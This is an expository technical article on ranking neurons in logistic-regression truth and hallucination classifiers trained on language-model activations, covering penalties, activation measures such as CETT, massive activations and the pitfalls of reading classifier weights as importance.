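# Ranking neurons by importance in a truth classifier trained on language model activations

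## What a truth classifier is and what a neuron ranking claims

A truth classifier, which interpretability researchers also call a probe, is a small statistical model that predicts from a large language model's internal activity whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. A researcher records some of the numbers the language model computes as it processes text, and the classifier learns which patterns in those numbers go with truth. A neuron ranking orders the classifier's individual input units by importance. People compute these rankings to learn where a language model represents truth, to build detectors that need only a few units, and to find places where changing the model's activity would change how truthful its output is.

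A neuron's high rank may mean that the classifier depends on the neuron, that the neuron helps predict truth, or that the language model itself depends on it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, open models released in 2022 and 2023, this vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so what an early layer added stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

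A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each token separately. If h is the vector that enters this network, hidden unit i computes

a_i = φ(u_i · h),

where u_i is a vector of learned numbers and φ is a simple non-linear function. (Many current models multiply in a second product of this kind, which does not matter here.) The network then adds a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + … + a_mv_m to the residual stream, where each v_i is another learned vector. The hidden unit is a neuron, and a_i is its activation on that token. A neuron can affect the rest of the model only through its output vector v_i.

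*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model from Google, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers. Some studies instead rank the coordinates of the residual stream and call those neurons too. Every layer can write to a residual stream coordinate, whereas a feed-forward neuron has its own input pattern and output vector.

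### The classifier and its penalties

The usual truth classifier is a logistic regression. It takes a vector x of activations, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(true) = sigmoid(w · x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b until the classifier gives high probability to the correct labels. Each weight determines how much its neuron's activation changes the odds of "true" when everything else is held fixed. If neuron j has weight 2, raising its activation by 1 multiplies those odds by e², about 7.4. The simplest ranking therefore sorts neurons by the absolute value of their weights.

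The training data alone rarely determine those weights. Cavus and colleagues started from 2,000 questions per dataset and gave their classifier all 348,160 neurons. With so many more inputs than examples, many different weight vectors fit the training set equally well, and a penalty on large weights determines which one training favours. The L1 penalty adds λ(|w_1| + |w_2| + …) to the quantity that training minimises, where λ sets the strength. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight has become, so most weights end at exactly zero. The L2 penalty adds λ(w_1² + w_2² + …). Its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so weights get small without reaching zero, and the weight is spread across neurons that carry the same signal.

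Researchers usually score a classifier by accuracy or by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off between true and false. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) report a classifier that got 64% of sentences right with a cut-off of 0.5, yet had an AUROC of 0.76. It ordered the sentences fairly well but scored too many of them above 0.5. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88, a value chosen on separate sentences, increased accuracy to 71%.

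### Two labels that both go by the name of truth

Some researchers label statements and others label the model's own answers. Both groups describe their classifiers as detecting truth or truthfulness.

With statement labels, a person supplies the sentence and the model only reads it. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and substituting the value from another element's row gives the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also uses given statements and explicitly sets aside correct question answering. Under its definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

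To create own-answer labels, the researcher has the model answer a question, compares the answer with a reference answer, and labels it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define the task this way, excluding refusals, and note that the resulting dataset is specific to the model under study. The same question can be labeled 1 for one model and 0 for another. This work is usually called hallucination detection. Wrong answers are often the positive class, in which case a positive weight means that the neuron is associated with wrong answers.

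A neuron that helps predict one label may be useless for the other. For example, models answer questions about obscure subjects badly, so a neuron that responds to obscure subjects helps predict whether an answer will be wrong. It does not help separate the two hydrogen sentences, because they share a subject. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that signals of this sort contribute substantially to predicting errors. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a classifier for Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.76 from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The AUROC was 0.85 at the token that held the answer.

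A neuron could also appear to track truth when it actually responds to sentences that conflict with what the model learned in training. Marks and Tegmark chose statements simple enough that their models had very likely learned the facts, so on their data this neuron would separate true from false statements very well. But if a model has learned something false and confidently repeats it, there is no conflict, and the neuron would not respond. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes the broader claim that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge and only secondarily truthfulness.

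Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifiers on the given statements and tested them on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. On given statements from topics held out of training, layer 20 was the most accurate of the five layers they tried, at 71%. On the model's own sentences, its accuracy fell to 60%, and layer 28 did best. They had no explanation for the shift. Part of the drop may come from the sentences, which were looser and harder to mark as plainly true or false ("Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" is generally false but true in winter). Anyone who had ranked the units of layer 20 would have been studying a layer that was no longer the best one for classifying the model's own sentences.

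A classifier's weights can also depend on the wording around a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares classifiers trained on bare statements with classifiers trained on statements that follow an instruction to judge correctness. For simple factual statements, the two weight vectors were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers, so a neuron's weight under one prompt is a poor guide to its weight under the other.

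Own-answer labels are further complicated because a model that gives a correct answer will usually also say, when asked, that the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected, using mathematics and film questions and four models of up to 14 billion parameters. Directions in the residual stream that Lu had fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. Lu kept only cases in which the model's verdict was confident, so the study does not measure how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. Still, the result shows that a unit with a high weight in a correctness classifier may be tracking the model's verdict on its answer.

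### Reliance, information and use

Reliance is the claim that the classifier's output depends on a neuron. Information is the claim that the neuron's activation, alone or with others, helps predict whether new examples are true. Use is the claim that the language model's output depends on the neuron in the way the ranking implies.

A toy example shows how they can differ. Suppose a tiny language model reads a statement and prints TRUE or FALSE, and someone trains a classifier on its activations for four statements. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Europe" are true, while "Rome is in Spain" and "Oslo is in Peru" are false. The model has four neurons. P has activation 1 when the text mentions Paris and 0 otherwise. T has activation 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise. C copies T, but no later part of the model uses C's output. K has activation 1 on every input. The model computes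 T − 0.5K and prints FALSE if the result is negative and TRUE otherwise.

P, T and C all have activations 1, 1, 0, 0 on the training set. An L1 penalty is the same however the classifier divides its weight among the three, so the training algorithm may well put all of it on P. Suppose that, among statements in general, half of those that mention Paris are true, and so are half of those that don't.

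| Neuron | Reliance | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (mentions Paris) | yes | no | no |
| T (statement is true) | no | yes | yes |
| C (copy of T, ignored later) | no | yes | no |
| K (always on) | no | no | yes |

P ranks first but is worthless, because the classifier labels "Paris is in Peru" as true. Setting K to zero makes the language model print TRUE for every statement, even though K looks irrelevant because a constant cannot predict anything. Adding an L2 penalty makes the classifier rely on P, T and C equally, although the language model has not changed. One weight of size w adds w² to the penalty, while three weights of w/3 add w²/3 in total and give the same predictions on the training set.

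Real models show the same gaps. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three ways to rank the 768 coordinates (neurons) of word representations in a multilingual BERT model by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and gender. The model made the most use of the top neurons from one ranking, but another ranking was better for predicting the attributes. They concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

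Marks and Tegmark found something similar for truth, using directions in the residual stream instead of single units. They trained two kinds of linear classifier on statements about cities: a logistic regression, and a simpler one whose direction runs from the average false statement to the average true one. The two were about equally accurate on a separate set of statements about Spanish words. They then added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements from that set and measured how far this moved the model's output towards TRUE, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence on true statements. The logistic regression's direction scored 0.13, and the simpler classifier's scored 0.77.

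### From grammar to truth

Researchers ranked neurons by classifier weight before they took an interest in truth. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of translation and language models, then ranked the neurons by absolute weight. The models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that transformers have since displaced, and the "neurons" were dimensions of the hidden state. The researchers combined L1 and L2 penalties because they expected some properties to be concentrated in a few neurons and others to be spread over correlated groups. They checked the rankings by setting activations to zero, either in the classifier's input or in the network itself. They found that closed word classes such as determiners depended on far fewer neurons than open classes such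 as verbs. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi surveyed this kind of work in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021).

The 2023 truth studies of Azaria and Mitchell and of Marks and Tegmark worked with whole activation vectors and did not rank single neurons. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was itself a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it had no single weight per input to sort by. Other researchers had been naming sets of neurons after what they seemed to do. Cavus and colleagues list "skill neurons", whose activations predict task labels, and "knowledge neurons", tied to the recall of facts. In 2025, researchers extended this practice to truth and hallucination. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found its set by tracing the model's own choice between two answers, without training a classifier. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) picked out "hallucination-associated"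 neurons by their weights in an L1 classifier with own-answer labels. Despite their related names, the two sets come from different labels and different kinds of evidence.

What a ranking needs to show depends on its purpose. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to shrink networks by removing unimportant neurons and to reduce bias by finding the neurons responsible for sensitive attributes. Gao and colleagues present their neurons both as indicators for detection and as points for intervention. Turning down a neuron is useful only if the model uses that neuron. Explaining why a model produces false statements also requires finding neurons it uses. To find where truth can be decoded, it is enough to know which neurons carry information about it.

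A detector that takes little compute also needs only information, so neuron C from the toy model would suffice. The harder test is whether the activations add anything to the information in the model's output, such as the probabilities of the words it chose. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined such output signals into one strong baseline and then added hidden states, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

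## Choosing which units to rank and how to measure their activity

Before computing a ranking, a researcher has to choose which units to rank, how to measure their activity, and the layer and token at which to record it. Each choice can change which units rank highest, even when it barely affects the classifier's accuracy.

### Residual-stream coordinates

The residual stream is a convenient place to train a detector because a single vector holds the combined output of all earlier layers. Ranking the vector's coordinates is harder to justify, because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

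Suppose the stream had only two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second varies at random. The truth direction is then (1, 0), and a classifier with an L2 penalty puts essentially all its weight on the first coordinate. If we rotate every activation vector by 45 degrees, the truth direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the weights of a retrained classifier rotate with the data. The products w · x stay the same, and so does the penalty, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. The new classifier gives every statement the same probability as the old one, but the two coordinates now tie in the ranking, whereas the first used to rank clearly higher.

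Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that this holds for L2 logistic regression with any rotation and any training set. It does not hold for L1. The absolute values of (0.71, 0.71) add up to 1.41, compared with 1 for (1, 0), so an L1 penalty favours directions along an axis. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a randomly oriented truth direction would have about 1/64 of its length along each axis, and no coordinate would stand out.

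The transformer also works equally well with rotated axes. Each of its parts reads from the residual stream and writes to it through learned matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix to match changes the coordinates but not the outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model of about 200 million parameters, after changing a normalisation step that depended slightly on the axes. The loss hardly changed.

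By this argument no coordinate should be special, yet they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the axes were random, these values would have been spread across many coordinates. They suspected the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, contrasts Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterward doesn't change the model that gradient descent produces, but it does change the one Adam produces. So there is some reason to treat residual coordinates as meaningful units, but it seems to come from a side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues also trained models whose streams were randomly rotated, and these performed just as well.

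### Feed-forward neurons and superposition

Feed-forward neurons are better units to rank, because the layer applies its non-linear function φ to each neuron separately. For example, if φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two neurons with inputs (1, −1) have outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the layer's axes are not arbitrary. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

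In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that preserved the model's preference for the right verb form while every other unit stayed at its average activation. Sets of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the same layers' outputs. With a better way of scoring units, about 200 neurons were almost enough. This is good evidence for preferring neurons to residual coordinates, although grammar may be concentrated in fewer units than truth is.

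A privileged basis still doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature, meaning a property of the input, because a model may represent more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more than two when each was rarely active. The directions of these stored features were not all at right angles, so activating one feature looked like slightly activating others, an effect called interference. This way of storing features is called superposition.

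Real language models have neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which superposition would explain. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers restricted to a few neurons to detect more than 100 features in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron seemed to respond only to French text, while another activated on six unrelated word sequences. Neurons with many meanings were common in early layers, and neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature appeared mainly in middle layers.

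Such a neuron can rank high in a truth classifier partly for reasons unrelated to truth. If it responds to both truth and place names, and the true statements in the training set mention more places than the false ones, its weight will reflect both. A low-ranked neuron may still help represent truth if the feature is spread over hundreds of neurons with small weights.

However, a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that even orthogonal features look mixed when measured along axes that don't line up with them. In the 45-degree example, both rotated coordinates respond to truth and to the random quantity, although there are only two features for two coordinates.

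### SAE features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to undo superposition. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. These directions, called SAE features, can lie at any angle to the original axes. A truth classifier can take feature activations as inputs in place of neuron activations.

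The main drawback is that the rebuilt vector differs from the original. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into a model, it adds the difference back as an error term so that the model's outputs stay the same. Some of the information about truth may be in that error term, where a ranking of features would miss it. Arora and colleagues list other problems, including the splitting of one concept across several features and the need to train the autoencoder. In their grammar experiments, the sets of neurons were about as small as the sets of SAE features.

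Neurons are the better starting point for most rankings because they need no extra training and their outputs account for everything the feed-forward layer computes from its input. SAE features are worth trying when a suitable autoencoder already exists and the top neurons are hard to interpret.

### Raw activation, standardised activation and CETT

In many current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

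a_j = φ(u_j · h) × (s_j · h).

Here h and u_j are as before, and s_j is a second learned vector. The factor φ(u_j · h) is the gate value, and s_j · h is the up-projection.

The simplest measure is the raw activation a_j, although some researchers record only the gate value under that name. Raw activations preserve the sign and need no further computation, but some neurons vary over a much wider range than others. Standardising fixes this by subtracting each neuron's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. A penalty then treats a typical change in any neuron alike, which also affects how to read the weights. (Standardising depends on the axes, so it breaks the exact equality in the rotation example.)

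CETT measures the size of the neuron's contribution to its layer's output:

CETT_j = |φ(u_j · h)| × |s_j · h| × ‖v_j‖ / ‖MLP(h)‖.

The product of the first two factors is the size of the activation. The third factor, ‖v_j‖, is the length of the neuron's output vector, which determines how far an activation of 1 moves the residual stream. The denominator is the length of the layer's whole output at that token. For example, a gate value of 2, an up-projection of −3, an output vector of length 0.5 and a layer output of length 30 give a CETT of 2 × 3 × 0.5 / 30 = 0.1.

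CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ReLU² Wins* to measure how many weak neurons a model could skip. They added up the outputs of all neurons below some threshold and divided the length of the sum by the length of the layer's output. In LLaMA-2-7B, dropping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2. Gao and colleagues applied the same ratio to one neuron at a time instead of relying on raw activation. They argued that a neuron with a high activation can still contribute little if its output vector is short. Dividing by the length of the layer's output also helps when comparing layers, since Zhang and colleagues found that neurons' average output grows with depth.

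CETT discards the sign of the activation. The CETTs in a layer also do not add up to 1, because neurons' outputs can point in different directions and partly cancel, so CETT is not really a neuron's share of the output. Gao and colleagues call it a measure of "causal efficacy", but a large contribution to one layer's output does not affect the answer if later layers do not use it. ‖v_j‖ is the same for every input to the language model, so standardising the classifier's features removes its effect.

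Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compared CETT with raw values (gate values, without the up-projection) in three medical models and one general model, using own-answer labels on medical questions. The best classifiers on the two measures had AUROCs within 0.003 of each other in seven of eight comparisons (four models at two token positions) and differed by 0.005 in the other. They also ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated wrong from correct answers, and compared the top-50 lists from the two measures within one layer of each model. The table gives the AUROCs at the token position used for that comparison.

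| Model | AUROC, raw | AUROC, CETT | Neurons in both top-50 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 1 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.791 | 1 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.768 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.860 | 4 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for building a detector, but it greatly affects which neurons are identified as important. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the measures is responsible, because CETT adds the up-projection, removes the sign and divides by the layer's output all at once. Researchers who publish a list of neurons should at least check whether a different measure produces a similar list.

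### Coordinates with very large activations

A few residual-stream coordinates have activations thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found them in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA-2-7B, where the two largest averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median size of about 0.2. These activations occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they stay nearly constant from one text to another. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces them to an early feed-forward block, and the residual stream then carries them forward.

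A classifier that reads activations at the full stop ending a single statement is using one of these tokens. The largest activations are nearly constant only relative to their size. The largest had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, compared with 0.3 for a coordinate of median size. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate therefore shifts the classifier's total by 1.4 per standard deviation, while the median-sized coordinate would need a weight of 4.7 to do the same. The penalty on weights barely restrains the large coordinate, and sorting by absolute weight puts it near the bottom even if the classifier relies on it. Sorting by the difference between the average true and average false activation can rank it too high, because a small relative difference is large in absolute terms. Standardising removes both distortions. Averaging over tokens can make things worse, since a single value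 of 2,500 among twenty tokens raises the average by 125.

These coordinates also distort ablations. When Sun and colleagues set just four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five standard tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting them to their means instead changed almost nothing. They work as constants that the model needs, like neuron K in the toy example. If coordinate 1415 appeared near the top of a truth ranking, setting it to zero would ruin the model's truthfulness along with its other abilities, and the result could easily be mistaken for confirmation of the ranking.

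Newer architectures may not eliminate massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a model without them by giving its attention layers explicit constant terms. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they reappeared in models of 160 and 290 million parameters, inside a separate channel reserved for the answer. A quick way to check for them is Sun and colleagues' rule of thumb, which counts an activation as massive if it is above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more.

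### Layer and token

Many researchers train a classifier at every layer and rank the units of the best one. Which layer is best can depend on the token position and the activation measure. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Vankadaru and colleagues' best layer was 15 at one token position, but at the other it was 25 with raw values and 28 with CETT. The AUROCs ranged only from 0.843 to 0.863. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids inflating the final score, but it does not make the best layer's neurons more important than those of a layer that scored almost as well.

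The token at which activations are read should suit the type of label. With statement labels, it has to come late enough for the model to have processed the whole claim. With own-answer labels, a researcher can read the end of the question, which gives a prediction before the model answers, or the answer itself, which usually carries more signal. The top neurons can change almost completely between positions, so a report should state the position precisely. Vankadaru and colleagues, for example, describe their main position both as the last token of the prompt and as the first generated token, which are different tokens.

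When an answer spans several tokens, averaging gives one number per neuron but doesn't show when the neuron was active. In French text, for example, Gurnee and colleagues note that an average cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words containing the answer, then averaged CETT separately over those tokens and over the rest of the response. Their positive class was the answer tokens of wrong responses, and everything else was negative. This was meant to exclude neurons that are active throughout a response. But every positive example comes from answer tokens and most negative ones do not, so a neuron that is active on answer tokens, whether or not the answer is right, can also get a positive weight.

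A classifier can use neurons from one layer or from all layers, which in Gemma 3 4B means 10,240 or 348,160 candidates. Using all layers makes it possible to compare neurons directly across layers and find combinations that no single layer contains, but it also makes chance findings more likely. If no neuron carried information about truth, about 348 across all layers would still pass a test that an uninformative neuron passes one time in a thousand, compared with about 10 in a single layer.

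## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear classifier

Ranking neurons by classifier weight is easy, but a neuron's weight depends on the range of its activations, which other neurons the classifier takes as input, and the regularization penalty used in training. Any of these can change a neuron's rank even if the neuron's relationship to truth stays the same.

### From weights to a ranking

Starting from recorded activations and labels, the procedure is:

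1. Set some statements aside for testing.
2. Standardise each neuron, using its mean and standard deviation on the training statements.
3. Fit a logistic regression, choosing the penalty strength by accuracy on statements kept out of the fit.
4. Check the accuracy on the test statements. If it is close to guessing, the weights aren't worth ranking.
5. Sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.

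If the classifier was fitted to raw activations, step 5 should sort by |w_j| × s_j instead, where s_j is the neuron's standard deviation. A neuron with weight 0.1 and standard deviation 10 typically shifts the classifier's score w · x by 0.1 × 10 = 1. A neuron with weight 1 and standard deviation 0.5 typically shifts it by only 0.5, but sorting by |w_j| alone would rank it higher.

Without a penalty, the two methods give the same ranking, because standardising a neuron multiplies its weight by s_j. With a penalty they can differ, because a penalty on raw weights makes the classifier rely less on neurons with a narrow range.

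To explain the classifier's verdict on a single statement, the corresponding quantity is

c_j = w_j(x_j − mean_j).

These contributions add up to the difference between the statement's score and the average score. Across the training set, the standard deviation of c_j is |w_j| × s_j, so the overall ranking sorts neurons by the typical size of their contributions. The order can be very different on a particular statement. Suppose a neuron has activation 10 on one statement in a hundred and 0 on the rest, so that its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. With a weight of 0.5, its overall importance is about 0.5. But on a statement where its activation is 10, it adds 0.5 × 9.9, or nearly 5, to the score.

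To decide how many neurons to keep, Dalvi and colleagues took the top-ranked ones until their absolute weights added up to a chosen percentage of the total.

### A neuron that only cancels noise

Scaling the weights correctly does not make them a measure of how each neuron relates to truth. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let d be noise with mean 0 and variance 4 that is independent of t. Two neurons have the activations

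n1 = t + d and n2 = d.

For example, d could be how familiar the subject of the statement is. Then n1 responds to both truth and familiarity, while n2 responds only to familiarity. The weights (1, −1) give n1 − n2 = t, so the classifier is always right.

The standard deviations are √5 ≈ 2.24 for n1 and 2 for n2, so the two neurons rank as almost equally important. But n2 has the same distribution on true and false statements, so a classifier that read only n2 would do no better than chance. Its weight is large because subtracting n2 removes the noise from n1. If d follows a normal distribution, n1 alone gives the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the pair. So the classifier relies on n2, and n2 adds information when n1 is available, but its large weight does not show that it responds to truth.

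This example comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors and want to know which sensors pick up the activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that records only the heartbeat. They also derived a correction. Let s = w · x be the classifier's score, with every neuron's mean subtracted first. Split each neuron's activation into a part proportional to the score and a remainder e_j that is uncorrelated with it:

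x_j = a_j s + e_j.

Here a_j measures how strongly neuron j reflects the signal that the classifier extracts. Taking the covariance of both sides with s removes the remainder and leaves

Cov(x_j, s) = a_j Var(s).

Since s is the weighted sum of all the neurons,

Cov(x_j, s) = Cov(x_j, x_1)w_1 + Cov(x_j, x_2)w_2 + …

The covariance between neuron j and the classifier's score s is the j-th entry of Σw, where w is the classifier's weight vector and Σ is the matrix of covariances between neurons. Dividing by the variance of the score gives a = Σw / Var(s). Var(s) is the same for every neuron, so it doesn't affect the order.

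In the example, n1 has variance 5, n2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariances by the weights gives

(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

The correction assigns all the truth signal to n1 and none to n2. Computing it requires only each neuron's covariance with the classifier's score, not the matrix itself, which would have about 121 billion entries for the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B.

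An uninformative input can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, only one of two sensors has an average that differs between the two conditions. Because the noise in the sensors is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. Multiplying each weight by its sensor's standard deviation reverses the order, but the uninformative sensor still gets a substantial score, about 0.77 against 1.81. The correction again gives (1, 0).

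They then tested the correction on simulated data in which they knew where the signal was. They mixed a weak signal with a strong distractor and random noise across 64 sensors, generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, and fitted logistic regressions. The raw weights had a correlation with the signal's true pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The corrected weights had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. All three sets of raw weights were consistently large in a corner of the sensor grid that held only the distractor. Penalties therefore reduced the problem but didn't solve it, and a neuron that keeps its high rank when the data are resampled may still have a large weight only because it helps cancel noise.

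Ranking by covariance can also mislead. If the classifier is poor, its score contains leftover noise, and neurons that carry this noise also get high values. A neuron that responds to something merely correlated with truth will also have a high covariance with the score. Covariance, like a difference between averages, can rank neurons with a very wide range too high. Dividing each covariance by the neuron's standard deviation avoids this and gives a correlation, up to a constant, but it also lowers the rank of neurons that carry a strong signal along with a lot of noise. In the simulation, ranking sensors by their correlation with the label recovered the true pattern less well (0.87) than ranking by covariance. Computing both seems sensible for language models, where a few units have enormous activations.

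The scaled weight |w_j| × s_j measures how much the classifier relies on neuron j, that is, how much the score changes when this neuron varies and the others stay fixed. It is the right measure for deciding which neurons to drop from a detector, since dropping n2 would lower accuracy by 31 points. The corrected value measures how strongly a neuron's activation, on its own, follows the signal the classifier has found. Neither quantity involves the language model's output, so neither is evidence that the model uses the neuron.

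### Neurons that carry the same signal

Weights are also misleading when several neurons carry the same information. Suppose that ten standardised neurons have identical activations, an eleventh carries a weaker, independent signal, and the fitted classifier gives the shared signal a total weight of 2 and the eleventh neuron a weight of 0.5.

As with neurons P, T and C in the toy example, an L2 penalty divides the shared weight equally. The eleventh neuron ranks first with a weight of 0.5, ahead of the ten neurons with 0.2 each, although the signal those ten share moves the score four times as much as the eleventh does. Adding more copies lowers the rank of each one. A language model that represented truth in a thousand similar neurons could have none of them near the top of the ranking.

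An L1 penalty doesn't favour equal shares, so one copy might get all the weight and rank first, while the other nine get weights of zero and rank last. Which copy gets the weight depends on details of the training algorithm. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so an L1 penalty usually favours some over others, but which ones it favours may depend on a few training examples and change with a new training sample.

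*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes L1 as a way to find a few neurons specialised in one concept and L2 as a way to find groups of neurons that represent it jointly. This is a reasonable guide to what each penalty favours, but a short list from an L1 classifier isn't evidence that only a few neurons represent truth. In the example, the L1 classifier can leave out nine of the ten copies.

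The elastic net adds the two penalties, with strength λ₁ for the L1 part and λ₂ for the L2 part. The L1 part is the same however the weight is divided among the ten copies, but the L2 part is smallest when they share it equally, so the classifier gives them equal weights. The L1 part still sets the weights of most uninformative neurons to zero. Strongly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the classifier together, which Zou and Hastie (2005) call the grouping effect in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They recommended the method particularly for data with many more inputs than examples, as is usual with language model activations.

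The elastic net gives all ten copies nonzero weights, but each copy still has only a tenth of the shared weight and ranks below the eleventh neuron. A researcher could instead group strongly correlated neurons and rank the groups by their combined weight. Haufe's correction also helps. If the two signals have variance 1, each copy has a covariance of 2 with the score and the eleventh neuron has a covariance of 0.5, no matter how the classifier divided the weight. But ten neurons tied at the top may suggest that all ten are needed, when any one of them would be enough.

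The elastic net also needs two penalty strengths rather than one, and accuracy may not help much in choosing them. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of values for English part-of-speech tagging. Accuracy was 94.0% without any penalty and 93.4% at the setting they chose, and several other settings gave accuracies between these. They pointed out that the two strengths directly control the ranking.

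### More neurons than examples

When a classifier has more neurons than training examples, the data can't determine the ranking. For example, a classifier might use three neurons and be trained on two statements, a true one with activations (2, 0, 1) and a false one with activations (0, 2, −1). The weights (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give a score of 1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one, but the first classifier doesn't use the third neuron and the second uses only that neuron.

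The difference between the two weight vectors is (0.5, −0.5, −1), and its dot product with each statement's activations is zero. Adding any multiple of it to the weights changes the ranking without changing either score. With 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons, there are at least 346,160 independent directions like this one. Some weights will generally also fit the training labels perfectly even if those labels are random, so perfect training accuracy means very little.

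The choice among the solutions then depends on the penalty. In the small example, the weights with the smallest L2 norm that give scores of 1 and −1 are (1/3, −1/3, 1/3), which rank all three neurons equally. An L1 penalty doesn't distinguish between the three solutions, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 in each.

The choice remains even without the penalty. If some weights separate the training set perfectly, doubling them makes every prediction more confident and reduces the training loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Marks and Tegmark note that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The statements closest to the boundary determine this separator, so the ranking may depend on a few unusual statements.

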